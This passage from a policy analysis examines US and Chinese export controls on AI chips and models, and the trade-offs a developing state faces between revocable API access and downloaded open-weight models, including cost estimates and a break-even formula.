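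That was convenient for most buyers, but it left the status of an earlier rule unclear. Since November 2023 the department had required a licence for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, and the framework had moved this requirement into a different section of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) recounts that companies asked whether the department was still enforcing the requirement.

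More than a year after its original announcement, the department answered that the older requirement still applied, in guidance that lawyers were circulating in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that non-enforcement had only ever covered rules based on a chip's destination, in sales that did not involve companies from China or the other embargoed countries. The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that this reassurance held only "until further notice".

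The department also changed other controls. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended for a year a rule that had extended the department's restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on selling certain advanced chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

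### The rule of November 2026

The department filed the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It removed the country caps and the control on closed weights. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), bases the new licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

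Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company are in the United States are exempt if the required reports go to the department. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company in the same city needs one.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" computing power at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, for data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries. Facilities that are linked and share work count together, so an operator renting 400 H100s to a Chinese company at each of two such sites would be over the limit. An operator already above the limit when the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The department says it will consider these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such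 as software that suggests products in an online shop.

Before this rule, American export controls did not stop a foreign data centre from renting its chips to a Chinese company. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the department has narrowed its old position on cloud services without abandoning it. Remote use is still not an export in itself, but the department now requires a licence for the chips if the seller or operator knows that they will serve such customers. The rule does not affect a health ministry that sends its clinic reports to an American model through an API.

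Most developing countries are better off under this rule than they would have been under the framework. Ghana has no cap, and a Ghanaian buyer without Chinese owners needs no licence. The comparison is less favourable for the five named countries, at least for small buyers. The framework would have let a Brazilian university import several hundred H100s with only a certificate. Morrison Foerster mentions only one of the framework's new licence exceptions as surviving, the one for chip manufacturing, so the university now seems to need a licence for even a small order.

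### What a planner could rely on

A Malaysian-owned company might want 10,000 H100s, or 158 million TPP, to run open-weight models for ministries and local businesses, and would rent out any spare capacity. A Brazilian company with the same plan would have been in the same position at every date.

| Date | Could it import the chips? | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2025 | Yes, without a licence | Whether new controls were coming |
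| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | Yes, if they shipped before 15 May | Whether later orders would fit under the national cap |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Yes in practice, though the written rule required a licence | When the replacement would come and what it would contain |
| From 19 November 2026 | Only with a licence, unless the buyer is American | How long a licence takes and how often the department refuses |

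Nobody would have refused this company its chips before November 2026, but in some ways the framework would have been easier to plan around than what followed. The company's order of 10,000 chips would have used a fifth of Malaysia's allowance, and the department had promised to publish whether each country had reached its cap. If Malaysia had reached its cap, the company could have applied to become an approved national operator, provided that Malaysia and the United States had made an arrangement. Relying on the low-volume exception alone would have been impractical, because at 1,700 chips a year the order would have taken about six years to fill.

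After May 2025 the company needed no permission but had no terms to plan around. Suppose it began building in January 2026 and expected its chips a year later. Two months before delivery it would have learned, with three days' notice, that it needed a licence. The rule includes a conditional 30-day grace period for chips already on their way, but this would not help with chips that had not left the factory.

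Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that starting a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 per cent of its value. If the Malaysian centre needed 15 megawatts and its losses were proportional, a year's delay would cost about $75 million and a three-month delay nearly $19 million. These Malaysian figures are only a rough guide because they are based on an American estimate.

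The cost depends largely on when the company learns it needs a licence. If it knows from the start that a licence takes three months, it can apply three months earlier and lose almost nothing. If it learns this only when the building is nearly finished, the same three months could cost the full $19 million.

### The American case

The United States has good reason to care where chips go after the first sale. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win*, smugglers and front companies repeatedly evaded earlier controls, and the government revised them in response. Chinese companies have a strong motive to keep trying to evade the controls. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* notes that leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba have acknowledged that the controls affect them.

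A control that covers only shipments to China is easy to evade by buying chips through a front company in a third country or renting them over the internet. The November rule is meant to close the rental route while still promoting the use of American technology abroad, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Any serious attempt to keep chips from China will therefore inconvenience some countries that have done nothing wrong.

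This argument supports watching resale and remote rental closely. It less clearly supports a cap on 120 countries, most of which had no obvious part in smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation also saw the framework as a way to draw companies in the middle tier towards American technology and away from Chinese suppliers. That may be sensible foreign policy, but telling a state to change its suppliers goes beyond asking it to help stop smuggling.

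The practical harm so far has been modest. Neither rule switched off a working model or restricted API access or downloadable weights. The department can also grant licences, and how readily it does so for the five countries matters more to them than the requirement itself. No outsider knows this yet, because the November rule is little more than two weeks old. If the department approves most applications within a month, Malaysian companies will mainly have extra paperwork.

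### Did the reversals do more harm than the rules?

The complaints that governments and others made at the time do not fit very well with the claim that Washington lost more trust by changing these rules so often than it would have lost by keeping any one of them. The complaints are only indirect evidence, but there is little direct evidence either way, because governments do not publish how far they trust the United States.

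Much of the anger came before any reversal. In January 2025, The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the framework as a "two-tiered world order" in which a few countries would dominate the rest. That April, Muzikarova (2025) warned that Central and Eastern Europeans might look to China if they could not rely on America. The think tank CNAS (2025) supported the framework's security aims but reported substantial concern among international partners about its complexity and its broad use of export controls. These are two opinion pieces and a policy comment, so they cannot show how many governments changed their plans. But the objections were to being ranked, or to the rule itself, and a ranking that never changed would have provoked them too.

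The May 2025 reversal was also what many of these critics wanted. The department dropped the framework amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. A government that complained and got what it wanted has some reason to trust Washington more, at least for a while.

The claim is much stronger for data centre builders. A company can adapt to a strict rule if it expects it to last, and the Malaysian example suggests that a surprise can cost far more than a known delay of the same length. Even here, part of the damage comes from short notice rather than the reversal itself. If the department had announced in May 2026 that licences for Malaysia would start in November, the policy would have changed just as much, but the company could have applied in time.

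*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (FR Tracker, 2025) notes in its preamble that the US Export Control Reform Act calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and also flexible enough to adapt. The department cited predictability when it gave companies four months to prepare in January 2025, but in November 2026 it gave most of them three days.

CNAS warned that even a brief pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. A long notice period gives smugglers the same opportunity, which is a reasonable argument for the shorter one. But the department could have exempted buyers who had signed contracts and begun construction, which would have protected most honest planners without inviting many new orders. Smugglers might have backdated some contracts, but that seems a smaller problem than leaving a finished data centre without chips.

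Governments may worry most about the precedent of a withdrawn offer. A ministry might have spent the spring of 2025 preparing the assurances that would double its country's chip allowance, then learned in May that the allowance no longer existed. It would have lost only that work, because its country could now import as many chips as it could pay for. But eighteen months later, the same country might have been among the five that needed licences, with no recognised assurances to cite. A state in that position would be right to ask for something more durable before it accepted inspections or gave up a supplier.

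A country's tier also did not predict its treatment very well. Britain was in the top tier, but its AI Security Institute lost access to Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026. Brazil and Ghana were in the same tier in 2025, but only Brazil now needs licences. The department eased its policy on certain chips for China in the same year it tightened the rules for Malaysia. An official in Washington could defend each decision separately, since they concern different products and risks, but an official in Accra would struggle to work out Ghana's standing from them.

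The rules treated American ownership more consistently. The framework let approved companies from the United States and its close allies build in middle-tier countries outside the national caps, and the November rule exempts American buyers from the licence requirement in all five named countries. The surest way for Brazil or Malaysia to bring in large numbers of advanced chips is therefore to let an American company own them, which leaves the state with only revocable access.

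## What does a downloaded model secure, and what can still be withheld?

A state that downloads a model has a copy that no American or Chinese company can switch off. For an ordinary job, such as summarising clinic reports, that may be most of what a ministry wants. But a working service also needs chips, a data centre and people who can run them, and the ministry will eventually want a newer model. Foreign companies and governments can still withhold much of this.

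### What the holder of the file keeps

A ministry can copy a weights file onto disks in two cities, and each copy works as well as the original. To run the model, it also needs serving software, which loads the weights into the chips' memory and answers requests. Several good serving programs are free. Neither the weights nor the software needs a connection to the developer, and a cautious ministry can prevent one by running the machines offline. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, gives open weights eight out of ten for operational control, partly because there is "nothing phoning home".

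A downloaded model is also fairly secure legally. American export controls apply only to items "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, which exclude most published, unclassified software and technology. Publishing means making an item available to the public without restricting how people pass it on, and posting a file on an open website counts. Once weights meet that test, a company generally needs no export licence to send them to Ghana, or even to China.

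The January 2025 framework took the same approach and exempted open weights. Just Security links the exemption partly to the backlash against a California bill that had covered open models.

The exclusion has weak points. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and a lawyer could argue that weights released on such terms are not fully "published". The Commerce Department can also amend the regulation that contains the exclusion. It has already made exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files used to make guns, and it could try to add one for powerful AI models. The courts might block this on free-speech grounds, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution. A new exception could stop an American website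 from distributing the weights, but it could not remove copies already downloaded in Accra.

### How many chips a national service needs

A model with a trillion parameters (weights) fills 1,000 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight. Engineers can compress it to 4 bits per weight, or 500 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of accuracy. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total and can hold either version.

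| Model | Bits per weight | Size | Eight-chip servers needed to load it | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights | 4 | 500 GB | 1 | 628 GB |
| One trillion weights | 8 | 1,000 GB | 1 | 128 GB |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 4 | 1,400 GB | 2 | 856 GB |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 8 | 2,800 GB | 3 | 584 GB |

The server uses some of the leftover memory for every conversation in progress. If each conversation takes one gigabyte, the 8-bit version of the trillion-weight model can handle at most about 128 at once, and the 4-bit version about 628. If one of the eight chips fails, the other seven have only 987 gigabytes, which is too little for the 8-bit version.

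Loading a model is much cheaper than serving a country with it. Suppose 100,000 health workers, teachers and officials each make 20 requests a day, and the average answer is 500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The service must then produce a billion tokens a day. If a fifth of them fall in the busiest hour, it must produce about 56,000 a second in that hour. A server might produce 5,000 a second with a model of this size, though the real figure varies a great deal with the model and the software. At that rate, the state would need 12 servers, or 15 with some spares.

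Fifteen servers at an assumed $350,000 each cost $5.25 million. Networking, power equipment and a suitable room might add $2 million. Spread over four years, that comes to about $1.8 million a year. Electricity, including cooling, would cost about $300,000 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and fifteen engineers at $60,000 each would cost $900,000. The total is around $3 million a year, or $30 per user.

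A small developing country could afford that, but the estimate depends heavily on how much the model writes. Many models reason at length before answering. If that raises the average output from 500 tokens to 5,000, the state needs about 140 servers, which would cost $49 million. A state that wants only a minimal fallback could instead buy two servers for $700,000 and ration their use after a cut-off.

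Smaller models need much less hardware. One with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and runs on a single good graphics card. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that states without advanced chips can run such models on ordinary servers and adapt them to local needs. He regards this as one of the main ways for poorer countries to gain AI capacity of their own.

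Almost everyone else has to buy the chips from American companies or, in smaller numbers, from Chinese ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint, and the November 2026 rule already requires a licence for them in five developing countries.

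A refusal to sell more chips would take effect slowly. The 15 servers in the example contain 120 chips, of which the service needs 96. If 5 per cent of the chips fail each year and engineers can move working chips between machines, the service could run at full capacity for a little over four years. But if use rises by half each year, the service would outgrow all 15 servers in about seven months.

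### Running the file in someone else's data centre

Many states would rent computers instead of buying them. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, only 30 of which had the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. The researchers call countries with no such chips in a public cloud "compute deserts". Their count leaves out private and government machines, so a compute desert may still have a few servers of its own.

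Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the best open models are mostly Chinese, and Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that African sovereign AI projects rely heavily on American clouds. A ministry could therefore easily end up running Chinese weights on American computers. Washington could make the weights hard to use by restricting access to those computers, even though Beijing could not recall the downloaded copy.

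After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering several measures against Chinese open models. The effects in this table are inferences from how each measure works, because none of the proposals had a final text.

| Measure | Position | Copy on the state's own machines | Copy on an American cloud | Later Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting Moonshot on the Entity List | Reportedly under consideration | No effect | Little direct effect | Could arrive more slowly if Moonshot loses American chips |
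| Making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models | Reportedly under consideration | No effect | The host would probably remove it | Harder to rent |
| Treasury sanctions | "On the table", according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | The copy runs, but American contractors might refuse to help | The host might well remove it | American download sites might not carry them |
| Senator Josh Hawley's bill to ban trade in AI models with China | Introduced in 2025 | No effect outside the United States | Depends on the final wording | American sites could not import them |
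| Removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | Ordered in the defence budget law of December 2025 | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Liability for hosts would matter more to a recipient state than the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may send to a company. Using Moonshot's model sends Moonshot nothing. But a cloud company that risked a lawsuit over every Chinese model on its servers would have an incentive to drop small customers, the same incentive that led companies to over-comply with sanctions. If it were dropped, the ministry would still have the model file, but it would need somewhere else to run it, possibly at short notice.

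Congress has so far controlled only what the US government buys and uses. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful.

Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is some evidence that broader limits would meet strong resistance. Its more than 200 signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and OpenAI joined a few days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The signatories urge policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argue that open models lower costs, help defenders find security flaws and keep customers from being tied to one supplier. They also defend distillation, which CEPA takes as an answer to the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material, although the letter never mentions Kimi.

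Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services, and free models increase demand for both. They argue almost entirely from American interests. That may reassure a recipient state more than an appeal to its welfare would, because companies tend to keep lobbying for what makes them money. But these companies would probably accept a compromise that protected American open models but not Chinese ones.

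### Skills, repairs and licence terms

The state may find it harder to recruit the fifteen engineers in the example than to pay them. They have to keep the service running at night, control who can use it and install security fixes. theCUBE Research warns that a customer who lacks these skills may hire a "sovereign managed service" and so bring back the outside dependence that the download had removed. But if the contractor leaves, the state still has the model file and can hire another contractor to run it. It would have no such file if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped serving it.

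The developer also has no duty to keep repairing an old model. A state can make some changes itself by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. This can take little data or time, and a ministry can use it to teach a model its own forms and terminology. Criminals can also use it to remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples can do this in minutes. The model's general knowledge stops at the date of its training, though software can supply newer documents along with each question.

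Licence terms are a smaller worry. Moonshot's clause applies to large hosting businesses, so it should not affect a ministry that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff. But it could require a regional cloud company that serves several governments to pay Moonshot or offer a different model.

### China's draft controls

New models are much easier to withhold than old ones, because a developer can choose not to publish them. Webster (2026) wrote in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that China's open releases "have kept coming", although observers have predicted since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 that Beijing would close off Chinese AI.

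The prediction became more plausible in July 2026. China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including by barring public release, according to a Reuters report summarised by CNAS (2026). The Financial Times reported that Beijing was also considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, but Reuters could not verify that story (Entrepreneur, *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*). In the same month, President Xi Jinping offered developing economies wider access to Chinese AI, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights a day ahead of schedule.

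On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. An exporter could not send a prohibited technology abroad at all and would need a licence for a restricted one. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the tests in the draft's annex. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of them:

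- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The draft would also restrict advanced AI agents, some chip designs and the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It would prohibit the export of models trained on what China calls its core data.

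According to AKE Group's *China* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. Its size would meet the second test, and its ranking would very likely meet the third. But the ministries would exempt technology that is already public, so they would not restrict the published version, though a successor of the same size would need a licence.

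The ministry explained to reporters that the difficulty of getting that licence would depend on how the model leaves China. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published the ministry's answers in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How a foreign ministry gets the restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
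| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on local devices | Outside the controls |
| As new weights that the developer publishes | Licence required, with automatic approval |
| On a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence required, with automatic approval available |
| Installed in the foreign ministry's own data centre | Licence required, with no general promise of automatic approval |

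With automatic licensing, the developer files an application and gets approval almost at once. The rule in the last row is the most restrictive, and it matters to states that want more than a public download. If a Chinese company wanted to install an unpublished model in Ghana's government data centre, the ministry in Beijing could review the application and refuse it. The ministry promises extra help with exports for capacity-building and technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hosts in Shanghai. A state that joined might therefore get easier terms, though the ministry did not say how much easier.

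The Chinese top-ten test would apply to the best open models themselves whenever a developer released a new one, while the American framework of January 2025 used the best open model only as a benchmark for closed ones. The Chinese draft is less restrictive on APIs than the June 2026 order against Anthropic. But it exempts APIs only from this export list, and Beijing could still privately press a company to limit foreign users.

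Exporters have had to register before transferring any listed technology since the day the ministries published the draft, but registration is not a licence. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The next day, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had done so for some of its models. These registrations suggest that both companies still intended to publish.

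The public comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so only the registration duty is in force, and the licence requirements are still a proposal.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* saw the draft as a potential shift in China's longtime support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop open releases but is not doing so. The column seems closer to the text, because the draft would approve open releases automatically. Until October a Chinese company could publish a model without asking the commerce ministry for an export licence. The draft's most important change is that the company would have to apply for one, and the ministry could later make approval harder without building a new system.

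Beijing also has reasons to keep approving releases. Open models hedge against American limits on China's access to computing power and widen the market for Chinese chips, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Those reasons could weaken if Chinese companies earned much more from their APIs, or if someone used a Chinese open model in a serious attack.

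### Is this Huawei again?

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks recipient states are about to repeat their experience with telephone networks. For two decades, Chinese state banks lent to customers of Huawei, the telecom equipment maker, on terms Western competitors could not match. Washington feared that Beijing would use the equipment to spy or to shut down networks in a war. There is no publicly confirmed case of China using a Huawei backdoor for state espionage. In Sharma's account, China's power came from the customers' dependence on equipment they could not easily replace.

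Replacement proved expensive for the United States when it told its rural carriers to remove Chinese equipment. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, but approved costs reached $4.98 billion and it had to provide another $3 billion. Six years later, the work is still unfinished.

Ethiopia is Sharma's main example from the developing world. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without asking Ethiopia to open its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government had awarded enormous contracts without competition, repayment stretched over a decade, and Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

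Sharma accepts that a downloaded model differs from a telephone exchange, because the owner can copy it and keep it forever. She expects dependence to come from the services, training and hardware around the weights. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to attract customers to its cloud, and Huawei trains engineers across Africa and Pakistan. When DeepSeek released its latest model in the spring, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. She thinks countries become dependent above all "because of the next release they don't have". A state that has built its services on Chinese models will want the newer version, and only the Chinese developer can supply it.

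This argument is weakest on the cost of changing supplier. Suppose the state in the earlier example has built 20 applications on one model, and two engineers need three weeks to move and retest each one. That is 120 weeks of work, or about $140,000 at the salary assumed above. The state can run the new model on the same $5.25 million of servers. To change supplier, Ethiopia would have had to replace radio masts and exchanges across the country while still owing the money for the old ones.

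Sharma largely concedes this for the present. She calls a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter "a shopper", and notes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. She worries that switching will get harder as engineers learn one family of models and accumulate software that fits no other. That could happen, especially where a state buys Chinese chips along with the model, as Malaysia briefly proposed. But states would see it happening gradually and could respond. Southeast Asia's main regional models already use both American and Chinese base models.

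Losing access to new releases also does less harm than losing access to spare parts, because a network without parts eventually stops working, while an old model gives the same answers as before. A state that uses a model to summarise clinic reports might do without the next release for years. The loss would matter much sooner in cyber defence, where attackers will use the newest models, or in any field where the state's companies compete with foreign firms that have better models.

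The Ethiopian case is also less discouraging than Sharma makes it sound. The country got a national network that no Western lender would finance on the same terms, but it took on debt and lost bargaining power. A state that adopts AI could lose bargaining power too. But if it downloads a free model, it won't have a $1.5 billion debt like Ethiopia's, so it can bargain from a better position.

Sharma's argument is stronger about governments than about companies. A ministry that dislikes Moonshot's terms can turn to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, and competition among them should keep prices low. But all four are subject to Chinese export law, just as American providers all answer to the Commerce Department. If Beijing stopped approving open releases, switching to another Chinese model would not help. Ethiopia's remedy of hiring a second Chinese vendor has the same limit.

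Such a change would affect many states. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 40 government-backed model projects outside the United States and China that disclose how they built their models. Of these, 19 started from an existing open model, and another four combined this with training from scratch. These projects would keep the models they have but would need a new base for later versions.

Other suppliers might provide a replacement model. After the June order, according to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". A customer would still need the weights to be sure of keeping it. American companies could also publish stronger open models, but Sharma thinks most American labs treat them as a side project. A state can prepare by keeping its own training examples and tests and buying chips that can run models from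 several countries. It could then change models within weeks, if someone were still publishing a better one.

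## When is a weaker permanent model worth more than a stronger revocable one?

A state that can run an open model may still prefer a better closed one while it has access. Whether that is sensible depends on how much better the closed model is, how likely a cut-off is, and how much damage a cut-off would do. A small calculation can combine these factors, but its numbers are all illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real ministry.

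### The break-even rule

Suppose a state can use a stronger model through an API or a weaker one it has downloaded. A state that chooses the API can still run the weaker model if API access stops.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Yearly value of the revocable model, after paying for it | 100 |
| o | Yearly value of the permanent model, after paying for servers and staff | 80 |
| h | Yearly chance of a permanent cut-off | varies |
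| S | Switching loss: the one-time cost of moving to the fallback after a cut-off, including lost service | 150 |
| r | Discount rate: how much less a benefit is worth for each year the state has to wait | 5% |

If one unit is $100,000, the stronger model is worth $10 million a year.

A state that relies on the permanent model from the start gets o every year. That income is worth o/r today, because a fund of that size earning interest at rate r would pay out o every year forever. In the example, it is worth 80 ÷ 0.05, or 1,600.

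Let V be the value today of using the revocable model with a fallback in reserve. A fund worth V would earn rV a year, so the revocable model should earn the same. It brings in a each year, but there is a chance h that the state drops from V to the value of the permanent model minus the switching loss:

rV = a + h × (o/r − S − V)

Solving for V gives:

V = (a + h × (o/r − S)) ÷ (r + h)

Revocable access is better if V is greater than o/r. Multiplying both sides of that condition by r + h gives:

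a + h × o/r − h × S > o + h × o/r

The term h × o/r is on both sides and cancels, which leaves the rule:

**a − o > h × S**

The stronger revocable model is worth more only if its extra value each year exceeds the expected loss from a cut-off that year. The discount rate does not affect this comparison because the state gets the extra value and bears the risk over the same period.

In the example, the break-even point is h = 20 ÷ 150, or 13.3 per cent a year. At a risk of 5 per cent, the state gains 20 a year against an expected loss of 7.5, and V is 1,725, which is more than the weaker model's 1,600. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is 30 and V falls to 1,560, so the state does better with the weaker model.

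The result depends as much on S as on h, and an S of 150 is a very heavy loss, equal to everything the stronger model provides in a year and a half. The earlier estimate for moving 20 applications to another model was $140,000 of engineers' time. Adding seven weeks without service would bring S to only about 15. The weaker model would then be the better choice only if the state expected more than one permanent cut-off a year.

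Temporary interruptions do even less harm. Anthropic's customers lost access to a model for 18 days in June 2026. If a state lost the better model for that long every year and used a substitute worth 80 in the meantime, it would lose about 1 of the 20 it gains each year from the better model.

A state with no fallback has no model after a cut-off, so S becomes the whole value of the permanent model, o/r, or 1,600. The break-even point falls to 20 ÷ 1,600, or 1.25 per cent. This is an extreme case, because most states could set up an open model after losing access. If that took two years, at a loss of 80 a year, S would be about 310 and the break-even point would be 6.5 per cent.

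### What an unused model is worth

Open weights therefore have value as insurance even if the state never uses them. At a 5 per cent risk, revocable access is worth 1,725 to a state with a fallback and 1,000 to a state that could never get one. The difference of 725 is equivalent to 72.5 a year for as long as access lasts. Even at a 1 per cent risk, the fallback is worth 14.5 a year.

These figures overstate the value of insurance if open models remain easy to download. A state that would otherwise need two years to set one up saves 160 units by preparing in advance. That is worth 8 units a year at a 5 per cent risk and 1.6 at 1 per cent, or $800,000 and $160,000 if a unit is $100,000. The two-server fallback described earlier costs about $175,000 a year over four years, before staff and electricity, and would restore only part of the service. A state at low risk might reasonably decide not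 to buy the servers, but it should still keep the model file in case downloads stop.

### How far behind are open models?

The gap between a and o depends partly on the capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's test score.

According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. It scored 337 on an index where the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. The lag of any model a ministry stores will grow the same way until the ministry replaces it.

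Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in the period to October 2025. It counted an open model as having caught up when the closed one was not significantly better. When it required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

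Open models also do better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on material that resembles the public tests. DeepSeek's own figures placed its V4 Pro model about two months behind, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a lag of about eight months on its tests, some of them unpublished (CAISI, 2026). A ministry's paperwork is not in any public benchmark, so the longer lags are probably a better guide to how a model will perform there. Some of the private results may understate open models' abilities, though, because outside companies that host the models sometimes run them badly.

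A short lag in months can also hide a large gap in ability if the leading model has just improved sharply. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in mid-June the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the new Claude Fable 5 scored 60. But Fable was switched off for everyone on 17 June, the date of that comparison.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones or falling further behind. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, while *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds no visible tendency for closed models to pull away. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, judged by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for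 open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

Such forecasts deserve little trust. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended the trend on one index and projected that the gap would close on that date, though it warned that a single benchmark was not the whole picture. On the day itself, Raschka measured the 93-day gap on a related index. Planners should probably assume a lag of three to eight months and prepare for it to grow or shrink.

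### What the lag does to the choice

The value a state loses from a lag depends on the type of work as well as the number of months. The table uses assumed losses of 1 a year per month of lag for routine work and 5 a year for demanding work, with S still at 150.

| Lag | Break-even risk, routine work | Break-even risk, demanding work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 months | 2.7% | 13.3% |
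| 8 months | 5.3% | 26.7% |
| 10 months | 6.7% | 33.3% |

A shrinking lag favours the permanent model, because the state gives up less by using it every day. It also makes that model a better fallback. A growing lag has the opposite effect on both. If developers stopped publishing new open models, a state with a four-month lag would be sixteen months behind a year later. On demanding work, the yearly gap would grow from 20 to 80, and the break-even risk would rise to 53 per cent. The state would then have good reason to accept considerable political risk for a better model.

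Switching can be slow or expensive even when the lag is short. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time a user needs to find a substitute. An open model could be only three months behind while a hospital system took a year to move to it, so a state could have a small a − o and a large S.

Price matters too, since a and o are values after costs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised API prices. A ministry running its own underused servers could pay much more. But if the cheaper model does a routine job equally well, o can exceed a, and the permanent model is then worth more even if there is no risk of a cut-off.

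### Tasks that need the best model

The lag is also only an average, and it varies widely between tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that open model with GPT-5.5, a closed model OpenAI released two months earlier.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
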